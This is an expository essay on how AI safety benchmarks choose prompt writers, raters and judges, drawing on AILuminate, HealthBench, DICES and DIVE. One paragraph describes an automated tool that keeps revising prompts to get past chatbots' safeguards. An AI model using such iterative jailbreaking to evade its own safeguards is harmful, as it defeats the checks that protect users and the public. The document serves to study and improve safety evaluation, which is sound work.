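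Much less is public about the people who wrote the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues don't name the three main suppliers or describe their staff. The suppliers had to record each prompt's original language and whether a language model had helped generate or translate it, so MLCommons should know how many prompts are translated. Outsiders can read a public sample of 10% of the practice prompts, about 1,200. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't tune their systems to them. That is a good reason to hide the prompts, but it doesn't explain why so little is known about the writers.

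We know even less about the raters, who worked for two unnamed companies. The paper doesn't give their number, countries, languages, expertise or rate of pay. But their instructions are public and fairly detailed. For example, raters had to judge the reply rather than the prompt, and flag borderline cases for further review. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines could be clearer and that the team should discuss them with raters more often.

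The paper also doesn't report how closely the three raters of each reply agreed. In a questionnaire about known ways benchmarks fail, the developers said they measure agreement and refine their methods until it is high, but without a figure, readers can't tell how high it was.

If we treat safety labels as subjective, around 19 attributes seem to apply to this labelling task. The paper clearly reports four of them: guidelines, recruitment through contractors, number of raters per item and majority vote. That gives a reporting score of roughly 0.2. A generous coder might also count pay, since the contractors were presumably paid, and training, because of the meetings with raters, which would raise the score to about 0.3.

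The questionnaire is useful, but its answers need checking too. The developers say in it that their LLM judges reliably produce few false alarms, while the main text describes the false alarm rate as high. Every answer is also dated 30 January 2015, five years before MLCommons existed. The date is surely a typing error, but it suggests that nobody checked the form very carefully.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce parts of a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Haber's team hired 14 people through the freelancing site Upwork to label 15,000 comments for online attacks. Eleven of the raters were Indonesian and two were Malaysian. Ten were women and four were men, and 12 spoke Indonesian at a native or near-native level. The team screened and trained all of them.

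These details show readers limits that they couldn't see from the labels alone. All fourteen raters were under 40, and eight were under 30. The three raters for each comment all agreed on whether it was an attack in only 49.4% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.314. These figures may make Haber's labels look worse than AILuminate's, but only because Haber's team published them. Buyers and regulators should be careful not to penalise teams for disclosing this kind of information.

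### How item writing narrows a benchmark

Raters can only judge replies to prompts that somebody wrote. Suppose the company in our running example tests its assistant on 12,000 prompts, and none involves slurs against group C, which makes up 10% of the population. The assistant may repeat those slurs whenever a user asks for them, and the benchmark won't detect it. Hiring another 200 raters from group C won't help, because they will never see such a reply.

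Translation is a common source of these gaps. MLCommons allowed AILuminate's main suppliers to write prompts in English and turn them into French, Hindi and Chinese with a mix of machine translation and human revision. Using the same prompts in every language lets an evaluator compare a system's safety across languages. But the topics, targets and insults are still the ones the original writer thought of, and a native speaker who revises the wording may not be free to replace them.

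A system can also appear safe because it misunderstands the request. In a pilot test of systems that answer questions about images, MLCommons translated English prompts into ten other languages. Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, while some open systems did so up to 14% of the time. Other open systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A low rate of unsafe answers in Hindi could therefore mean that a system is careful or that it understands Hindi poorly. Evaluators can partly tell which by asking harmless questions of similar difficulty in Hindi and checking whether the system understands them.

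Harm categories can also contain assumptions. AILuminate treats all locales the same way, and its definition of hate covers only attacks based on "sensitive, personal characteristics". The benchmark allows systems to demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. In India, where some occupations are closely associated with caste, an insult about a person's job can also be an insult about their caste. A rater who doesn't know this could apply the definition faithfully and pass a reply that contains such an insult.

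MLCommons is developing a separate test for social bias, which so far covers only gender stereotypes documented in English-speaking US settings, such as the idea that ballet is for girls. Starting with documented stereotypes gives the researchers some evidence that they are measuring a real prejudice, but it also favours places where stereotypes have already been studied. A system could do well on this test and still repeat stereotypes about a region or tribe that no prompt mentions.

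A fixed list of prompts probably also understates what a persistent user could obtain, whoever writes them. PRISM Eval, a company that worked with MLCommons, built a tool that keeps revising a prompt to get past a system's safeguards. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another.

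### Local writers and matched red teamers

One remedy is to have people with local knowledge write the prompts. MLCommons tried this with Hindi prompts from Tattle Civic Tech, which combined specialists' advice with data from its earlier Uli plugin project. The writers had much more control than a Hindi speaker correcting a translation would have, because they could choose the situations themselves.

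Tattle's prompts covered only two of AILuminate's 12 hazards. Ghosh and colleagues leave the comparison with the main suppliers' Hindi prompts to a separate report, so we can't tell from their paper whether the local prompts exposed more unsafe replies. It would be worth running local and main-supplier prompts on the same systems whenever a benchmark adds a language, since local writing costs more and funders will want to know what they get for the extra money.

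A more basic problem for many African languages is that both chatbots and LLM judges often handle them poorly. Without an LLM judge that works well in a language, an evaluator would need people to label far more of the replies, so good prompts alone wouldn't be enough. Masakhane, a grassroots organisation that supports language technology by and for Africans, is studying which languages are ready for a version of AILuminate.

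A second remedy is to direct the people who attack the system and choose carefully who labels the results. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that gives red teamers instructions built from variable parts, such as a type of harm and a group it might target. Red teamers who choose their own attacks may all try the same few. With assigned combinations, the organisers can see which ones they have covered and where the system fails, and Weidinger and colleagues report that this extra detail came at no additional cost.

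STAR also matches raters' demographics to the group a harm concerns, so that women, for example, assess attacks on women. Weidinger and colleagues found that this made the labels more sensitive. When raters disagree, STAR adds an arbitration step that takes their different viewpoints into account, whereas a majority vote discards the minority's view.

More sensitive labels are probably an improvement where outsiders tend to miss coded insults. They aren't always more accurate, because a rater can also see harm where most members of the targeted group would not. Matching also depends on the organisers choosing the right groups. If they leave out group C, no red teamer will receive an instruction about it.

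Tattle's and STAR's approaches could work well together. Local writers would decide which harms and groups to list, and red teamers would then cover the combinations systematically. However, this makes results harder to compare between countries. A developer could address this by keeping a shared core of translated prompts, adding a local set for each country, and publishing results for the two sets separately.

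Reporting core and local results separately matters because the core set will usually be larger. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe answers to 10 of 1,000 core prompts and 6 of 100 local ones. The rates are 1% and 6%, but the combined rate is about 1.5%, which would hide most of the local problem.

### What a new benchmark should publish

Two recent documentation standards could hold much of this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026; a different Ghosh from AILuminate's lead author) draws on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with practitioners to set out what should accompany a result. Its framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, running, maintenance and publication. The resulting website combines existing records on 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, and flags results that lack documentation or can't be compared with others.

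Those records are poor. The median benchmark's documentation was only 10.7% complete, measured against the framework's fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues collect information automatically where they can, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. That seems wise, but the card will still have a gap wherever a developer never recorded a fact, such as who wrote the prompts.

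Croissant-RAI, which Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) introduce in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, is a set of labelled fields that a developer publishes alongside a dataset, in a format that search engines and other software can read. Several of the fields match the steps of the audit:

| Audit question | What to publish | Croissant-RAI field |
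|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harms? | Names, employers, countries, conflicts of interest, and harms left out | No dedicated field; `dataLimitations` for the omissions |
| Who wrote the items? | Number and countries of writers, original language of each item, any use of translation or language models | `dataCollection` |
| Who labelled the answers? | Number of raters, recruitment, languages, expertise and relevant background | `annotatorDemographics`, `dataAnnotationPlatform` |
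| Under what conditions? | Full instructions, training and pay | `dataAnnotationProtocol`; no separate field for training or pay |
| How did the developers settle disagreement? | Raters per item, agreement and aggregation rule | `annotationsPerItem`, `dataAnnotationAnalysis` |

All the fields in the table accept free text, so software can find a description of the raters but can't easily compare two benchmarks or tell whether a description is correct. Somebody still has to read what developers enter. For example, in Jain and colleagues' entry for ROOTS, a large collection of text for training language models, the field for biases contains a passage about safety ratings of conversations that seems to belong to another dataset.

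A better example is their entry for DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings. It gives the gender, age group and ethnicity of the 104 raters, and discloses that the developers removed another 19 for poor work. The raters signed a form consenting to the collection of these details.

Publishing such details can put raters at risk. DICES-350 has two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. These make 30 possible combinations with an average of about 3.5 raters each, so some may contain a single person. If a developer published every rating with the rater's full profile, an acquaintance might recognise that person and look up their opinions on sex, religion or politics. The risk is greater in a small panel such as Haber's, where only one of the 14 raters came from the island of Flores.

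Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting background information that helps to interpret the labels, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive facts when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. For example, raters' political orientation might help to explain their ratings of election advice, but recording it would be reckless in a country where they could lose their jobs over it.

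The safest option is to publish separate totals for gender, age and so on, without the combinations, but outsiders then can't check whether the groups rated the same items differently. A reasonable compromise is to publish each group's ratings only where the group is large enough, and to let vetted researchers see the rest under an agreement. In our imaginary population, a representative panel of 2,000 raters would include about 200 people from group C, so their combined ratings would reveal little about any one of them. A panel of 30 would include about three, and the developer should probably keep their ratings private. Instructions, training and standard rates of pay don't identify anyone, so developers can publish them for panels of any size.

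## Deciding whose judgement a safety question needs

Once a developer has published who its raters were, an outsider can ask whether they were the right people. That depends on what the developer asked them to decide. A verdict such as "this assistant is safe enough to release" combines at least three questions:

1. Behaviour: what will the system do, and how often?
2. Severity: how bad is that, and for whom?
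3. Acceptability: how much of that risk should people accept in return for the system's benefits?

How an AI system behaves is a factual question, although it can be very hard to answer. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on values, including who has the right to impose it on others. Judging how severe a harm is involves both facts and values. A liver specialist can estimate the damage from a wrong dose, but a patient knows better what living with it is like.

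Splitting the questions is useful because people who are good at answering one may have no special ability or authority to answer the others. The questions still overlap, though. Somebody must decide which harms matter before anyone can test for them, as *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out, so values affect even the behaviour question.

### A pathogen and a joke

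Suppose a user asks our imaginary company's assistant how to make a virus more contagious, and it replies with a page of laboratory instructions. To judge its behaviour, we need to know whether the instructions would work. A layperson can't tell, because alarming instructions may contain a mistake that makes them useless, and a routine detail such as a storage temperature may be what an attacker was missing. Virologists and biosecurity specialists can judge this much better.

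Severity is less contentious here because almost everyone agrees an epidemic would be terrible. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people would die and which countries would suffer most.

Whether a risk is acceptable is a separate question from how large it is. Suppose experts estimate that releasing the assistant adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. They also estimate that its medical advice saves 50 lives a year. On expected deaths alone, the company should release it. Many people would still want more protection against a catastrophe, and a virologist's training doesn't settle whether they are right. Virologists may also have a stake in the answer, since strict refusals could obstruct their research.

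Suppose a user asks for a joke that demeans the religion of group C. Behaviour is fairly easy to establish, since anyone can make the request 100 times and count the jokes, although a rater may need to know the religion to notice a coded insult. Severity is much harder to judge. Researchers call this kind of harm representational. In the definition quoted by *Measuring What Matters* (2025), it occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a social group. The paper covers 104 measures of such harm, some of which count how often a group appears in a system's output. Such a count can't distinguish an affectionate joke from a cruel one, but members of the religion usually can, because they know how outsiders have used similar jokes against them.

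They don't have the only claim to decide what is acceptable, though. A rule against all jokes about religion would also stop satire of powerful clergy and the jokes that believers tell about themselves. Judges need rare knowledge to establish what the system does in the pathogen case and how harmful the joke is in the religious one. In both cases, other people have a reasonable claim to help set the limit.

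### Experts and the facts they can't see

Forum AI, a company that has experts evaluate AI answers on politics and breaking news, makes a direct case for expertise in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, a statement of its own method. It accepts that a large pool of ordinary raters can tell whether an answer is coherent, but argues that the median rater doesn't know enough to judge whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations presents each side's best arguments fairly. Averaging more of these ratings won't supply the missing knowledge.

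Forum AI looks for people who can fairly explain views they don't share. It also wants them to be well known, on the theory that someone with a reputation to protect is harder to pressure. It mixes professions because a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic will each notice different errors in an answer about a disputed military strike.

This argument is strong for questions of behaviour, including the pathogen case, but Forum AI's business depends on it, and the statement contains no data comparing the company's experts with ordinary raters. Reputation could also have the opposite of the effect the company wants, because an expert who has publicly defended a position for decades may be reluctant to admit that an AI system has a point.

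The main objection is that knowing a subject doesn't give anyone authority over the risks that other people bear. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, question how much we should rely on experts even for facts. They complain that medical AI research often treats human opinion as the truth about a treatment even when data exist on what happened to patients. This makes it hard to build, or even recognise, a system that outperforms every human expert. They compare the situation to medicine before the 1990s, when the evidence-based medicine movement tried to reduce doctors' reliance on individual opinion.

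A defender of experts can reply that outcomes are often known too late. Nobody should wait for an epidemic to learn whether the assistant's instructions worked. Somebody also has to choose which outcomes to count, such as extra months of life or freedom from pain. It seems sensible to use outcome data where it exists, and experts' judgement where it doesn't or where collecting it would be dangerous.

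### Policy raters and users

Experts such as virologists are too scarce to provide all the ratings for a company that needs 36,000. Trained raters who apply a written policy offer some of the same advantages as written law. A user who thinks the assistant wrongly refused a request can look up the rule, if the company publishes it. Two raters in different cities should reach the same verdict, and the company can judge this year's model by the same standard as last year's. Raters also don't have to reveal their religion or politics.

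The objection is that the policy already contains the important value judgements, and raters have to apply it even when they think it is wrong. A careful rater for AILuminate would have to pass a reply that demeans people for their profession, however cruel it was. Researchers have also measured gaps between policy raters' verdicts and those of more diverse raters. Defenders can answer that a bad written rule is easier to find and correct than a bad instinct shared by 2,000 people. That is true if outsiders can read the policy and raters can report the absurd results it produces.

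Users have a different claim to judge safety, because they know what they use the system for. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thinks the industry has relied too heavily on general benchmarks. She wants evaluations tailored to the many ways people use AI in daily life, and compares them to drug trials, in which researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. A drug that is safe for a healthy adult may be dangerous for a pregnant woman, and a chatbot's answer about fasting could be fine for one user and harmful to another.

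West's argument about what to test also affects whom to ask. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to documenting evaluations, recommends being specific about evaluators. It notes that even for a "general-purpose" system, recruiting particular groups of users can be valuable, such as people who might use it in high-risk fields. Researchers can also watch what users do, because a doctor who reads a transcript can tell whether the advice was correct, but not whether a worried parent would understand it and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of this kind of use.

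Users, however, are poor judges of harm to other people. The person who asked for the joke about group C's religion may be delighted with it. Users can also like answers that harm them, such as a warm reply that confirms a false belief. These are good reasons not to treat user satisfaction as a measure of safety, but users' evidence is still just as valuable on behaviour and on harms they notice in their own lives.

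### Affected people and the wider public

Advocates of participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help design it, often use the slogan "nothing about us without us". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, identify two arguments behind such demands: that people have a right to a meaningful voice in systems that affect their community, and that they know things designers don't, such as how a system is likely to work in practice. *Which Humans?* (2025) argues that the communities an AI system is most likely to affect should help create the frameworks for evaluating it. It adds that frameworks written only by large companies may lack transparency and make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

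The argument from knowledge is particularly strong for the joke. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) applies it to AI-generated pictures, using community members' own definitions of appropriate representation. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) recommends discussing images with people from the culture, because evaluators who fill in a form must fit their views into categories that researchers chose. In the study, discussion revealed disagreements about what representation is and helped to resolve them. A believer who can only mark a joke "safe" or "unsafe" cannot explain that it would be fine without the last line.

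But it is often unclear who counts as affected, or who can speak for them. Group C's religion includes devout believers, lapsed ones and people who tell these jokes themselves. In the pathogen case, everybody is affected, so the principle barely narrows the choice. Affected people may also lack some of the skills needed to prevent the harm. Chasalow and Levy note that protecting rights such as due process can take specialist knowledge, which may come from legal advocates outside the group. They also warn, citing earlier work, that designers who "stand in" for a community risk building in false assumptions about what its members want. A reasonable response is to invite members with different views and let them choose their own advocates.

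The wider public has the strongest claim to judge whether a risk is acceptable, especially when it falls on everyone. People who have never used the assistant could die in an epidemic it helped to start, and they could also miss out on medicines that better research tools might produce. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* argues that risk thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions, or fair deliberation centred on the people a system may affect. A company's executives don't obviously fit any of these examples.

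Most people know very little about virology, but organisers can partly solve this by giving a cross-section of the public the experts' estimates and enough time to question them, as some public-input exercises do. A more difficult problem is that a majority may happily accept harm to a minority. Chasalow and Levy describe American life insurers in the 1880s that charged Black customers the normal premium for two-thirds of the normal benefit, and defended this with mortality statistics. Campaigners replied both that the statistics couldn't predict the future and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the statistics. By the same reasoning, if 80% of people in a survey find the joke harmless, that doesn't settle whether the other 20% must put up with it. The public can set a limit on risk, but probably only within rights that a vote can't remove.

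### Officers who must answer for the decision

None of these judges has to answer for the consequences in court, whereas a regulator can fine a company and a court can question its officers. The case for giving those officers the final decision is that people decide more carefully when they are held responsible, and that it would be unfair to punish them for a decision they didn't make. Officers can also see the safeguards, costs and test results together, which no single group of raters can do.

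The main objection is that self-evaluation creates a conflict of interest. Forum AI observes that even people acting in good faith will feel pressure to define success in a way that suits the company. Liability also encourages officers to think about harms that could end in a lawsuit, and in many countries a demeaning joke about a religion seldom leads to one.

One reply is that officers can be accountable for meeting a standard they didn't set. A bridge's chief engineer certifies that the bridge will carry the legally required load, but doesn't choose that load. An AI company's officer could similarly certify that a system meets limits set by a public body, and be held accountable if the certificate is false.

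### A benchmark built by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how much a benchmark can cover with one kind of judge, in this case physicians. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria for marking a system's replies, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. The criteria come from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians cover 49 languages and 26 specialties, Stanford professor Nigam Shah told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

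OpenAI chose physicians because it wanted the benchmark to reflect the standards and priorities of healthcare professionals. Fierce Healthcare doesn't report how the company recruited or vetted the physicians. As with OpenAI's red teamers, the number of countries doesn't show how evenly the physicians were spread across them.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative points penalise mistakes, and the score for a reply is:

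score = points for all criteria that apply to the reply ÷ total positive points available

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from tests of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding after treatment and has falling blood pressure. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never tells the clinician to call for emergency help. Any final score below 0 becomes 0.

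The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help. On these four criteria it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which counts as a score of 0. If the penalty had been 5 points, the same reply would have scored 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08. Whether the reply mentions fluids is a question of behaviour, and the size of the penalty is a judgement of severity, so HealthBench's physicians answered both.

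*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a transparent rationale. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from medical guidelines. That makes the reasons for each criterion easier to trace, although committees of people wrote the guidelines too.

Value judgements may make up most of what HealthBench's physicians contributed. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify a set of the benchmark's shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, but the models agreed with one another only moderately, so the figure is rough.

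Borgohain and Mariathas also measured how often the physicians agreed, using 60,896 judgements by 186 of the 262 physicians on whether a reply met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, about the same as their agreement with GPT-4.1, the language model that routinely scores replies for the benchmark.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because they judged that replies met the criteria 77% of the time. Two ratings drawn at random would differ with a probability of about 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.354, or 0.36, far below the usual minimum of 0.667.

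Physicians split in 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they split in only 13.4%, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Clearer conversations would therefore probably help more than replacing the harshest or most lenient doctors, though Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only a small part of the disagreement. In 94% of cases there were exactly two physicians, so a split left no majority. OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional has at least three physicians adjudicate each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

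OpenAI also compared its models with physicians who wrote their own replies. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians can still set the standard, just as a football referee needn't play better than the players, but we can't justify their role by assuming that they would always give better advice than the system.

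### The wrong country's experts, and missing patients

A physician's expertise may not apply in another country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. A language model drafted changes, and Japanese physicians selected, revised and reviewed them. Some changes were simple, such as replacing a foreign emergency number with Japan's 119, but others affected the medical content. In a case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have penalised a reply that correctly described the Japanese product's ingredients.

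The team compared the localised benchmark with a plain machine translation. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria the team had modified, compared with 7.3% from noise when grading was repeated. The two versions ranked the 18 models in a broadly similar order. Someone who looked only at the ranking could easily conclude that translation was good enough, even though the translated benchmark penalised correct advice for Japanese patients.

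A similar question applies to patients. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) praises the benchmark for simulating a "patient's voice", but reports that most of its conversations are synthetic and 85% are in English. Of the 1,030 conversations that mention a patient's age, only 147 involve someone over 65. Liu and Liu recommend working with patient advocacy groups to produce better conversations. Clinicians' judgement is also central to newer benchmarks of AI for patients' own use, such as *PatientAgentBench* (2026), for which clinicians reviewed the 102 criteria.

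Research on rheumatoid arthritis gives some idea of what patients could add. OMERACT, a conference held every two years, decides which outcomes clinical trials in rheumatology should measure. The experts' original lists left out fatigue and sleep, although fatigue is common in the disease. *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness* cites estimates that 42% to 90% of patients have it, and that only pain bothers them more. Patients have taken part in OMERACT since 2002, and Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, credit them with drawing attention to fatigue, which the conference then added to its core outcomes for the disease.

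Kirwan and de Wit relied partly on their own experience of the conference, so their account isn't a neutral test. But focus groups also support it. In *Validation of the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health*, patients confirmed almost everything on an expert list of the ways arthritis affects people's lives, and raised 66 categories that weren't on it.

HealthBench could have similar gaps. Patients might have asked for criteria on whether they could afford the recommended treatment, or whether a list of rare side effects would scare them into stopping their medicine. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by having patients mark a sample of the same replies and propose missing criteria. Kirwan and de Wit found that patients needed information beforehand, training and continuing support to take a full part, so the test would need to provide these.

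### What "representative" can mean

Whether adding patients would make HealthBench representative depends on what "representative" means. Chasalow and Levy trace the word through the history of statistics and politics and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone", because people use it for different things. At least three meanings matter for a safety panel.

A proportionate panel has the same mix of groups as the population. In our imaginary population, a panel of 100 people would have 70 from group A, 20 from group B and 10 from group C. A proportionate panel is the natural choice for estimating what share of the population would object to a reply.

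A panel can instead include enough people from every relevant group to learn what each group thinks. A panel of 40, 30 and 30 covers group C much better than a proportionate one, but its overall average doesn't describe the population unless an analyst reweights it. Chasalow and Levy cite researchers who call a dataset "user-representative" when it has equal numbers from every subgroup, which is nearly the opposite of a proportionate sample.

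Finally, a representative can be someone with authority to speak for others, such as a member of parliament. Ten people drawn at random from group C may resemble the group closely, but they have no authority to speak for it. A delegate elected by the group's religious councils has that authority, but may be older and more devout than most members.

The choice of panel members should depend on what they have to do. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with the history of American crop statistics. In 1862, a farming magazine asked readers in each town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were valuable because they were unlike their neighbours. By the 1920s their estimates were proving inaccurate, so the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms. The reporters' farms then needed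 to be typical, and the department eventually turned to random sampling.

Safety raters can be in either position. If a company asks a rater whether a joke offends her, she is like a farmer reporting on her own farm, and the company should sample people like her in known proportions. If it asks whether the joke would offend her community, she needs to know the community well. If it asks her to accept the joke on the community's behalf, she needs the community's permission. A company that recruits raters for their own reactions and then treats their answers as the community's consent is using a panel chosen for a different question.

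A panel also cannot match the population in every respect. A panel with the right mix of ages and ethnic groups may have nobody from a small religion. The organisers have to decide which characteristics matter, and would be wise to publish their reasons, since they can exclude a group without meaning to.

### Equitable and just panels

An evaluation can use a panel that is representative in one of these ways and still be neither equitable nor just. It is equitable if it doesn't systematically miss harms to any group. It is just if the people affected have a fair say and the developer doesn't exploit them.

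Suppose a proportionate panel of 100 rates the joke about group C's religion. Nine of the ten members from group C find it demeaning, as do 12 of the other 90. Only 21 of the 100 object, so the joke passes by majority vote. The same will happen with other jokes about that religion, so the evaluation is inequitable even though the panel is representative of the population.

Reporting the results by group would reveal the problem, because 90% of group C objected, compared with 13% of everyone else. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) discuss how to report a system's performance separately for different groups. They warn that the design of such an evaluation can help or harm people, including those who supply the data.

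The people who write the marking criteria can also cause an evaluation to miss harms to a group. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that a review of failures by Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model, showed the need for an item on replies that fail to challenge the premise of a biased question. Without that item, even a perfectly balanced panel would have had nowhere to record the failure.

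An evaluation can be equitable and still unjust. The company might hire 200 people from group C, pay them badly to read thousands of insults about their religion, and get excellent labels. If it then releases the assistant unchanged and advertises that the community took part, it has detected the harm while exploiting the people who suffer it. Chasalow and Levy discuss this as "participation-washing", and note that arguments about who is on a panel can distract from whether anyone should deploy the system at all.

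A just process can also miss a harm. Suppose the company pays its panel well and gives group C's elected delegates a real vote on the limits. Members of group C often take a particular blood pressure drug, and the assistant recommends a dose that slowly damages the kidneys. Nobody on the panel notices, because the damage takes years to appear. The evaluation therefore misses a harm that falls mainly on one group and that a pharmacologist might have caught quickly.

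So a developer usually needs several kinds of judge for one release, and should decide in advance which question each will answer. The order matters as well. People deciding how much risk to accept need the experts' estimates first, and affected people should help to choose the harms before the experts start measuring them. The matches below are reasonable defaults:

| Safety question | Who should judge | Reason |
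|---|---|---|
| Would this reply help someone to make a pathogen? | Virologists and biosecurity specialists | Laypeople can't tell a working method from a plausible one, and nobody can safely wait for the outcome |
| How much added risk of an epidemic is acceptable? | A cross-section of the public, informed by experts and working through a legitimate public body | Everyone bears the risk and shares the benefits |
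| Does this joke break the written policy? | Trained policy raters | They can apply one rule consistently to thousands of replies |
| Does the joke demean a religion, and how badly? | Members of the religion with different views and levels of observance | They recognise coded insults and bear the harm |
| Should the assistant refuse all such jokes? | The public and members of the religion together, within rights that a majority can't remove | The rule limits everyone's speech, but the harm falls on a few |
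| Is this medical advice correct? | Physicians who know the patient's health system, with data on real outcomes where available | Drugs, guidelines and emergency services differ between countries |
| Can people understand and follow the advice? | Users like those who will rely on it | Experts can't reliably predict how a worried layperson will act |
| Which effects of an illness or treatment should the test cover? | Patients and physicians together | Physicians know the medicine, but have overlooked symptoms that matter to patients |
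| Does the system meet the agreed limits, and may the company release it? | A legally answerable officer, with checks by a third-party evaluator | Someone must answer for the decision, and that person may have an interest in approving it |

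## Which differences between people change their safety ratings

A company might ask members of group C to judge jokes about their religion to give them a say, and also because it expects them to rate the jokes differently from everyone else. Researchers can test that expectation by having many people of known age, gender, ethnicity or country rate the same items.

Groups differ only a little in their average safety ratings, and a person's group is a poor predictor of how that person will rate. Yet different groups would give opposite verdicts on some items. These findings are compatible, and choosing raters requires understanding why.

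### The DICES conversations

Safety datasets usually have three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups of people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a set with many more ratings per item, the DICES-350 conversations mentioned earlier. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns. Then 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

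The team removed 19 raters for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of them were men, although men made up half of the original pool, and none of the 19 were Latino. The men may have been more careless, but someone who sincerely finds every conversation harmless looks much like someone who isn't reading, so a quality check can remove some of the disagreement that a study is meant to measure.

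The remaining 104 raters chose "safe" just over 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%. Aroyo and colleagues report few findings by group, mostly about how much members of each ethnic group agreed with one another. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability. White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer, and multiracial raters the smallest. This is fairly weak evidence about the groups in general, because each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 raters and a different group ranked first on each measure.

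The gap between the raters and Google's in-house safety experts was larger. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

A companion set, DICES-990, contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Each person rated only some of the conversations.

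Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) later found that raters' demographics explained little about their ratings in DICES-350. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, they used demographics to predict ratings in five datasets. The largest coefficient in DICES-350 was 0.56, for race. In the other four datasets, the largest coefficients ranged from 1.35, for age in ratings of offensive comments, to 2.53, for age in ratings of communication between doctors and patients.

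Xu and colleagues suggest that harmfulness is too complex a judgement for demographics to predict well, but the rating scale and the choice of raters are other possible explanations. Coefficients depend on the scale, and DICES raters had three possible answers, whereas the offensiveness raters had five. Xu and colleagues list all 123 raters, which suggests they included the 19 that Aroyo's team had discarded. Careless answers from those raters would blur any real difference between groups.

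### The DIVE images

DIVE is a larger study of AI-generated images, designed to compare groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, sorted 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting image into biased, sexually explicit and violent content. They recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom from all 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. After quality checks they had 637 raters, who judged about 50 pairs each, so each pair received about 32 ratings.

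Each rater scored an image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Raters | Mean score, harm to self | Mean score, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
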